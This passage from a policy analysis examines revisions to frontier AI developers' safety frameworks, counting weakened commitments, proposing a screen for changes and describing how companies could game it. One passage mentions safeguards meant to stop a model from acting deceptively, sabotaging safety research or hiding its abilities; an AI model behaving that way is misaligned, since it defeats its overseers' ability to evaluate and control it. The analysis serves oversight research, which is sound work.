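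For Meta, which clause decides the result depends on how strictly the evaluator reads the framework. A strict evaluator would stop at the High threshold, though a lenient one could accept that the old text already allowed release there once safeguards had reduced the risk. The change from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the Critical threshold is harder to excuse on those grounds. Authority is rated "unsure" because either of two named officers can now approve a release that used to need a leadership team's approval, and an officer who also runs model development would be a poor check on it.

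### How many commitments weakened

Zhu's counts cover the six revisions and seven others. The percentages in the third column are weakenings as a share of old commitments. The last column gives the share of weakenings that the developer did not clearly announce.

| Revision | Old commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakenings not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
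| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 (64%) | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 (81%) | 4 | 26 | 77% |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.1 | 60 | 4 (7%) | 0 | 1 | None, given the marked-up copy |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 (73%) | 2 | 10 | 63% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 (52%) | 7 | 8 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 (15%) | 10 | 11 | 100% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 (22%) | 13 | 57 | 55% |
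| Microsoft, first to second version | 40 | 9 (23%) | 4 | 8 | 89% |
| Naver, first to second version | 17 | 11 (65%) | 4 | 9 | 91% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 (2%) | 0 | 0 | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 (40%) | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 (2%) | 3 | 5 | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 (50%) | 10 | 10 | No account |

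Developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of 306 traced changes (75%), excluding Anthropic's version 3.1, which Zhu traced separately. (The rows add up to 307 because Zhu gives two different totals for DeepMind's version 3.0.) Excluding any single developer leaves the share between 67% and 78%, and excluding changes that were looser in one respect and stricter in another lowers it to 70%. The overall share was 78% in revisions published before 2026 and 72% in those published since.

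The 306 changes exclude the 173 commitments that developers added. Meta added 57, five times as many as it weakened. A framework can therefore grow while most of the changes to its existing commitments weaken them. Whether the public is better protected depends on what the added commitments do, which the counts do not measure.

Clear announcements were missing for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Among the larger groups of changes, removals had the highest share without one, at 74%. Weakenings lacked a clear announcement more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, though the gap was only two percentage points in Anthropic's version 3.0. If direction made no difference, at least seven of eight revisions would show a gap in this direction about 4% of the time. This result is suggestive, but several of the eight revisions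 come from the same companies, and some contain only two or four strengthenings.

### Why "is anything weaker?" flags every revision

Each of the 13 revisions weakened its framework in at least one way. A screen that sent the whole document for review whenever any part became weaker would have flagged them all, without distinguishing Anthropic's rewrite from the ten-day update in which xAI weakened a single commitment.

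This follows largely from the length of the documents. Suppose a framework has *n* commitments and each has a chance *w* of weakening in a given revision, independently of the others. Then

chance of at least one weakening = 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ.

The frameworks in the twelve main comparisons had about 45 commitments on average. If revisions weakened an average of only 5% of commitments, 90% of revisions would contain at least one weakening, and if they weakened 2%, 60% would. Even a developer trying hard to improve its framework would therefore often fail a screen that rejects any revision with a weakening. Across the twelve comparisons, the actual share of commitments weakened was 43%.

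The remedy is to apply the four questions to each change and let the evaluation stage sort those that get a "yes". In xAI's ten-day update, 41 of the 42 old commitments would pass. In Anthropic's version 3.0, at least 56 of the 69 would go on to evaluation. The screen then helps the evaluator decide where to look, but it still does not identify which losses matter.

The evaluator also cannot sort revisions by counting weakenings. Anthropic's version 2.2, which Zhu did not trace, amended one footnote and excluded a class of insiders from a security standard. Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates", but according to the policy's changelog, the company had given up a central 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A rule that required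 ten weakenings before sending a revision out for review would have missed both changes.

The evaluation stage also has to sort the flagged changes because outside reviewers could not handle all of them. If three people spent a month on each of the 230 weakenings, the work would take 690 person-months. Developers published the revisions over about 21 months, so keeping up would have required about 33 full-time reviewers. Six people could manage two external reviews a year for each developer, but that schedule is realistic only if the evaluator clears most flagged changes internally or groups those that concern the same danger.

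Some revisions may still pass the screen without a flag. The screen flagged all 13 revisions tested, but even if those were a random sample, the true flag rate could be as low as 79% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic's version 3.2 is a good candidate to pass because all three changes the company lists strengthen the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in oversight. Zhu did not trace that revision, but Anthropic published a marked-up copy that anyone could use to check it.

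### A small revision as a check on over-flagging

A test that sends every modest clarification to an outside body would get in the way of maintenance. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy is a good case for checking whether a test does this. The company issued it five weeks after the rewrite, mainly to answer readers' questions, and 56 of the 60 old commitments kept their force.

Zhu counts four weakenings and one addition but does not list all five. Comparing the text with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows five changes that fit that count.

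- **Freedom to pause.** Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. This takes nothing away, so it passes the screen.
- **The research threshold.** Anthropic ruled out the reading based on researchers' productivity and required that automation be a plausible cause of the faster progress. It also added a second way to cross the threshold, which is for models to replace all its research staff at a competitive cost.
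- **The definition of "highly capable".** In version 3.0, this included a model that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy or weapons, although Anthropic planned to test only for AI research at first. In version 3.1, it depends on the AI research threshold alone. The definition helps to determine when Anthropic must commission an outside review.
- **Internal models.** Anthropic used to compare an internal model's risks with those of its public models. It now compares them with those of any model in an earlier risk report.
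- **Internal feedback.** "Separate internal reviewers" became feedback that the company solicits from unspecified staff.

The change to the rule on internal models shows why a screener cannot rely on a first impression. Suppose a risk report covers an internal model more dangerous than any public one, and Anthropic then builds a second internal model that is just as dangerous. Version 3.0 required the next report to cover the second model, but version 3.1 may not. Version 3.1 is stricter if Anthropic has released a more dangerous public model since its last report, because that model no longer raises the threshold for covering internal ones. The change therefore loosens the rule in some cases and tightens it in others, and Zhu's rules code such changes as weakenings.

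On the lenient reading, only the change to internal feedback needs an outside opinion, because it clearly allows less independent review. A company officer could clear the other three. The new threshold excludes an interpretation that Anthropic says it never intended, the definition of "highly capable" now matches what the company was actually testing, and the earlier report would already have analysed a danger like the one posed by the second internal model.

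On the strict reading, all four need approval because nobody could be sure that Anthropic's models would stay below the research threshold until the next report. METR later thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed that threshold.

The screen did not flag too many commitments in this case. It would have cleared more than nine in ten of the old commitments, and each of the four it flagged has an identifiable loss on at least one fair reading. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic calls the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledges that the new threshold involves "some substantive changes".

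The consequences are harder to defend, because waiting up to 60 days for approval of a clearer threshold would be a poor use of everyone's time. But the company could have handled the ambiguity in the meantime by applying both readings of the old wording and responding to whichever its models crossed first. It could also have avoided one of the four reviews by keeping the word "separate". The approver should deal with changes like these in days. If approvers regularly took the full 60 in practice, the strict reading would be too strict for small revisions.

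### Where careful readers would disagree

Some disagreements are about what the old text means. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to test models "routinely" to see whether they needed a full assessment, which was due after six months of accumulated improvements. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that "routinely" sets no schedule and asks for a firm commitment to a full assessment every six months. A commenter writing as part of Anthropic replies that the policy already says this. The reply fits the changelog's summary, but the critic has a point about the clause itself, because the full assessment depends on an earlier check that has no date. The screen gives the same result under either reading, since even the company's reading doubles the old interval. The dispute would matter to an evaluator estimating how much protection was lost.

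It can also be unclear what counts as the old commitment. The escape clause made Anthropic's written commitment to pause conditional, but in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader says that employees never described it to him that way. The test compares only published texts, so it ignores these conversations. That makes the test easier to apply, but it understates the loss to people who had relied on what staff told them.

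The first version also contained a passage on rivals that supports the stronger interpretation. Anthropic would let a model drop to a lower safety level if the world's defences improved, but not because competitors' models were dangerous too. It wrote that "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk" did not make it acceptable for its own to do so, and said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". An evaluator who started from this passage would see the later comparisons with rivals as a larger change than would an evaluator who started from the escape clause.

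Readers can also agree about every clause and still disagree about the revision. Williams and Freund came to view version 3.0 fairly favourably. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but recommends that it reverse course on version 3.0. Both judgements are compatible with path 4. Under the test, someone outside the company should decide, and that approver would have to choose between these views.

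Readers who disagree about how near a model was to a threshold will disagree most about the final path. On the lenient reading, five of the six revisions move to a lighter path, and for all but DeepMind's version 3.1 the only reason is that the evaluator no longer assumes a model was near a threshold. To settle this, the developer would have to publish, with each revision, how far its best models were from each threshold the revision affects, because clearer drafting would not be enough.

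### Limits of judging past revisions

The proposed rules were developed with many of these revisions in view, so they unsurprisingly catch the clauses that critics complained about. Hindsight also affects individual verdicts. An evaluator of Anthropic's version 3.1 in April 2026 could not have read METR's later assessment of the July models, and might have chosen path 3 with good reason.

The sample is also small. The 13 revisions come from seven developers, and Anthropic and xAI account for seven of the revisions. The six in the first table were picked for their differences, so they are useful for finding problems but not for estimating how often revisions would need approval. Zhu's coding relied heavily on language models, as did the checks on it. A second evaluator might assign different paths, and nobody has measured how often two people applying the four questions would agree.

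Published text doesn't fully show what a company does. The company may have continued a practice after removing the commitment to it, or dropped a practice it still promises. System cards and internal test results could change several of the "unsure" answers.

The most serious gap is that nobody has measured whether a flagged change caused harm. The precision of a screen is

harmful changes flagged / all changes flagged.

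The 13 revisions contain at least 234 weakenings, counting only Zhu's, and the number that have caused harm is unknown. It might be zero so far, since a looser clause does no damage until a model or an attacker tests it. Even after an incident, an investigator would have to show that the old wording would have prevented it, which requires knowing how the company would have behaved under that wording. Without that evidence, the exercise can show how the test sorts revisions but not whether the sorting makes anyone safer.

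OpenAI's forthcoming rewrite offers a fairer trial of the test. On the day it appears, before critics have pointed out the important clauses, two teams could separately apply the four questions, predict the effects of each flagged change, and publish their answers and predictions. Readers could compare the answers immediately and check the predictions a year later.

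## How developers could game the test and what would counter it

Developers drafted the revisions of 2024 to 2026 without expecting anyone to ask four questions about each change. Once they expect the questions, they will draft with them in mind. Even a drafter acting in good faith will look for wording that avoids a 60-day wait if they don't want one.

### Five small cuts

A developer can get past the evaluation stage by splitting a large change into small ones. The screen flags every cut regardless of size, but the evaluator then judges whether the loss is discernible, and a small loss may not be. Suppose the evaluator sends a change to outside review only if it cuts the safety buffer by at least 15%. A developer could go from a fourfold buffer to a twofold one in five equal steps, each multiplying the buffer by 2^(−1/5), or about 0.87. Each step is then a cut of about 13%, too small to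 trigger outside review.

| Revision | Buffer | Fall since the previous version | Fall since the last externally reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 3.48 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 3.03 | 13% | 24% |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13% | 34% |
| 4 | 2.30 | 13% | 43% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 13% | 50% |

The 15% trigger never fires if the evaluator compares each version with the one before. It fires at the second revision if the evaluator compares each version with the last one that an outside body reviewed. If capability doubles every four months, the rate used earlier, the five cuts together reduce the warning time by four months.

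Only an external review should reset the baseline, and only for the commitments the reviewer examined. Otherwise a developer could submit a trivial edit for review and reset the baseline for every commitment.

A developer can also spread a loss over several clauses. In the earlier example, the developer tests every three months, needs two months to respond and could be wrong by half a doubling. It needs a buffer of 1.75 doublings and has two, or a fourfold buffer. Suppose it cuts the fourfold buffer by 10% and lets both the testing interval and the response time grow by 10%. The buffer is now 1.85 doublings and the developer needs 1.88, so three changes that each look minor have used up the whole margin. The evaluator should therefore redo the full calculation against the baseline whenever any input changes.

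No public evidence shows a developer deliberately splitting a large change into smaller ones, but small changes have added up. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model could go three months before a scheduled assessment. The limit rose to six months in 2024, and since July 2026 a model can wait about seven months for a regular report. Anthropic gave reasons each time, and a company that was learning from experience could make the same series of changes. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline would reveal the cumulative change whether or not it was deliberate.

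### Weakenings among the additions

A developer could bundle a weakening with popular additions to sway the evaluator and distract readers. The offset rule protects the evaluator's judgement because unrelated improvements earn no credit, but readers are harder to protect.

Google DeepMind titled its announcement of version 3.0 "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". Zhu's counts imply that the announcement clearly identified five of the eight added commitments and three of the seven strengthened ones, but none of the 17 weakened ones. Its account of version 3.1 clearly identified 14 changes, but none of the six weakenings. Anthropic also opened the announcement of its own version 3.0 with improvements, promising to "reinforce what has worked well to date", though it went on to explain the loss of the pause commitment at length.

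The remedy is a list that puts the weakenings first and states the direction of every change. A marked-up copy is not enough because, as Zhu warns, a developer could mark every edit without flagging the material ones. An outsider should check the list by independently classifying a random sample of the changes. If a developer mislabelled five of 60 changes, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If the outsider finds one clear error, the whole list should go back to the developer.

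### Why weakenings go unannounced

Zhu considers two explanations for such gaps, both from the sociology of organisations.

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a large organisation, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how far the whole has drifted. Similarly, the people who write a safety framework's changelog would record the changes they intended and overlook others. This would explain why some changes go unannounced, but not why weakenings would be omitted more often than strengthenings.

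The other explanation is decoupling, a gap between what an organisation displays and what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, and Nils Brunsson later called a similar pattern organised hypocrisy. An organisation that wants to look responsible will describe what it has added and say less about what it has loosened. This does predict the difference in Zhu's data, where developers were less likely to clearly announce a weakening than a strengthening.

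Zhu thinks decoupling fits the difference better, but does not infer intent. The people who write the changelog may just be proud of the new measures. A blind spot can also form when each author describes their own part honestly.

The evidence for decoupling is also fairly weak. The difference almost disappears if partial announcements count, and chance could easily produce what is left. The difference is therefore mainly in how clearly developers stated the direction of a change, and a habit of writing neutral phrases such as "adjusting the cadence" could explain some of it.

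Requiring developers to list every change would help show which explanation is right. If blind spots are the cause, developers will report the direction of each change accurately once they see the full list. If the cause is a gap between what developers display and what they practice, they will keep describing weakenings in mild terms, and the outside check will matter more. The test can be used before this is settled, because it classifies changes by what they permit, not by why the developer made them.

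### Vague words and new readings

A developer can use vague terms to game the test in two steps. It first revises the framework to replace a figure with a word such as "substantial". Months later, it interprets that word generously when it assesses a particular model. The test misses the second step because it screens only revisions, and the developer has not revised anything. The buffer question can catch the first step, since the loss of a number counts as a possible reduction, but an evaluator may clear the change because nothing has become less safe yet.

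Several developers have made the first move. Google DeepMind dropped its twofold figure and xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty. In the smallest example, Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in its definition of a "net new" catastrophic outcome when it replaced its framework file in March 2025. This turned a complete list of the ways an outcome could be new into a list of examples. Zhu judged the edit immaterial. But Zhu's rules also usually treat dropping an example as immaterial, so a developer could remove an item that the original text guaranteed by making two edits that each pass. No public case shows a developer later using such a gap, though outsiders would rarely be able to see it happen.

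A developer that replaces a number with words should have to state how the new wording applies to its most recent models and to a few hypothetical results on either side of the old figure. DeepMind, for instance, could state whether research that runs 50% faster is "substantially" faster. A later decision that contradicts one of these cases would count as a revision.

A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows that the interpretation of a framework can matter a great deal even when its text hasn't changed. The model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model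 from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with California's law, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

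OpenAI may have meant this all along. But it concedes, according to Nolan, that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company applied the High cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability had reached High, even though it lacked definitive evidence. The same caution about autonomy might have required the extra safeguards.

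The test should treat an interpretation as a revision whenever a careful outsider could have read the text more strictly. Each such interpretation would get its own row in the list and go through the four questions. The stricter reading would apply until the evaluator clears the interpretation, much as courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Critics might respond by claiming strict readings of many passages, so they should have to show that the wording supports them. Interpretations that a company keeps internal are harder to catch, but reviewers could ask for them during an annual compliance review, such as the one Anthropic already commissions.

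### Commitments that move

A developer can defeat the list of changes by moving a commitment out of the screened document, because the screener never sees the commitment in its new place. Zhu found eight such moves in the revisions that came with an account, six of which developers did not clearly announce. Screeners can solve much of the problem by reading a framework and its companion documents as one text, but a developer could respond by creating more documents.

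OpenAI already has several such documents, for ordinary reasons. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, including practices that go beyond the law, while the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to legal requirements. The technology news site InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published a framework in November 2026 for managing safety over a model's whole life cycle. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used these documents to loosen a commitment. But a commitment that moved from the framework published under California's law into a voluntary document could lose its legal force even if its wording stayed the same.

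Each commitment should therefore have a permanent number, and a public index should show where it appears. If a number vanishes from the index, the screener should treat the commitment as removed. When two documents differ, the stricter wording should apply. For example, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in its main policy on 2 April 2026. According to the changelog that Zhu reprints from the company's compliance framework, the matching threshold there was next revised on 8 June, so the two documents may have set different thresholds for more than nine weeks.

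### Friendly reviewers and repeated emergencies

A developer could choose a lenient reviewer, though there is no record of this because no developer is known to have asked an outside body to approve a framework revision. OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, but assigning reviewers through a shared fund would be a stronger safeguard.

Even with independence rules, a developer could keep asking reviewers until one agrees. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly approve a harmful change 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, a developer that quietly consulted three of them would have a 49% chance of getting at least one approval, and could publish only that opinion. To prevent this, a public register should record each request before the review starts and include every opinion. The reviewer should also receive the full list of changes,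 because a developer might otherwise ask only about the improvements.

A developer could get around the waiting periods by claiming urgency. Urgency can be real. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. But a developer in that position needs no exemption, because it can always add protection without waiting for review.

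Commercial pressure can also push developers to move fast. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework appeared soon after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". OpenAI did not claim an emergency, and the proposed rules would not count a planned launch as one.

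A developer could still declare a new emergency each time a 30-day exemption runs out, giving a slightly different reason. Capping urgent changes to each commitment at a total of 30 days in any twelve months, whatever the reasons, would prevent this.

### The case for promising little

All these countermeasures make it harder to loosen a promise, so they strengthen a serious objection to the whole design. Developers can weaken only the promises they have made, so their safest course is to promise very little.

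Suppose two developers both test their models every six months. One originally promised to test every three months and later changed its framework, while the other only ever promised "appropriate" testing. The public gets the same protection from both, but only the first has to justify itself to an outside body, perhaps wait 60 days, and face headlines about a broken promise. A company drafting its first framework would notice this and copy the second developer.

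The actual record shows the same pattern. Anthropic had the highest score in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues and has published nine versions of its policy, so it would have faced many reviews. Cohere had the lowest score, but Zhu's collection contains only one version of its framework, so the test would never have flagged it.

The law adds to developers' incentive to write vague frameworks. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the test also made mistakes harder to correct, lawyers would have another reason to remove every specific figure before publication. Frameworks could lose ambitious promises, which can drive work inside a company long before anyone tries to enforce them, and the public could be left with weaker frameworks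 even if the test stopped every harmful weakening.

The trade-off is easier to see in symbols. Let *v* be the value of a promise to the developer, *q* the chance that it will later want to loosen the promise, and *w* the cost of the review it would then face. The developer makes the promise only if

*v* > *q* · *w*.

If *q* is 40% and a review causes a 60-day delay, the promise has to be worth at least 24 days of delay. The test raises *w*. The countermeasures below either change the other two terms or remove the choice.

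**Minimum content rules** require every framework to contain certain commitments, which takes the choice away from developers. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes committee amendments to the state's AI safety bill that required capability thresholds. But a developer can satisfy such a rule by setting a very high or very vague threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

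A higher minimum standard could start with practices that some developers already promise. In the scores from Stelling and colleagues, the gap between the median developer and one that matched the best of its peers on every criterion is widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive is zero, and seven of the twelve developers score zero on internal audit. A law could require a risk executive and internal audit without waiting for new research.

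Large developers might even support this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called in August for California to strengthen its law, after lobbying against the law the year before. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules could hold back OpenAI's competitors. The existing law's revenue threshold limits that risk for small companies.

A floor removes the advantage of an empty framework, but developers still have a reason to promise nothing above it.

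**Credit for trial commitments** raises *v*. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones is such a trial. According to InfoQ, Dario Amodei had proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first, but he argues that even 14 would prevent a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Under the test, Anthropic could label the wait as a trial in its framework, with an end date and a promise to publish the results. Letting the trial lapse would then not count as a weakening, and the results could serve as evidence in a later miscalibration claim.

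Only commitments that go beyond the existing framework should be labelled trials, so that developers can't relabel old promises. A remaining weakness is that the public may not give developers credit for these commitments. InfoQ found few supporters among the replies to Amodei's announcement and to a similar one from OpenAI. Regulators and rating organisations would be steadier sources of credit.

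**Expiry dates** lower *q*. A developer may be confident that a testing interval will suit its models for the next year but not for the next five. If the promise ends on a stated date, the developer has less reason to fear making it. If this lowered *q* from 40% to 10%, the promise would have to be worth only six days of delay.

A developer could put an expiry date on every commitment, so that its framework weakens automatically every year. To prevent this, a commitment should stay in force past its date if a model is near the relevant threshold, unless the external approver agrees to let it lapse. This rule makes expiry dates less attractive to developers, but without it developers could easily use them to get around the test.

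Even with these countermeasures, the test cannot show whether a framework was weak from the start. Someone has to rate how strong each framework is separately and publish the rating beside the framework's record of changes. Zhu recommends that researchers who score frameworks name the version they scored and score the framework again after each revision.

It is hard to know how strongly developers would react. In Zhu's data, 121 of the 173 added commitments come from the six revisions published since California's law took effect in January 2026. Excluding Meta's 57 leaves 64, still more than the 52 in the six earlier revisions. The prospect of fines evidently did not stop developers from adding commitments. But California and the EU required some of that content, so we can't tell from the counts which commitments were voluntary.
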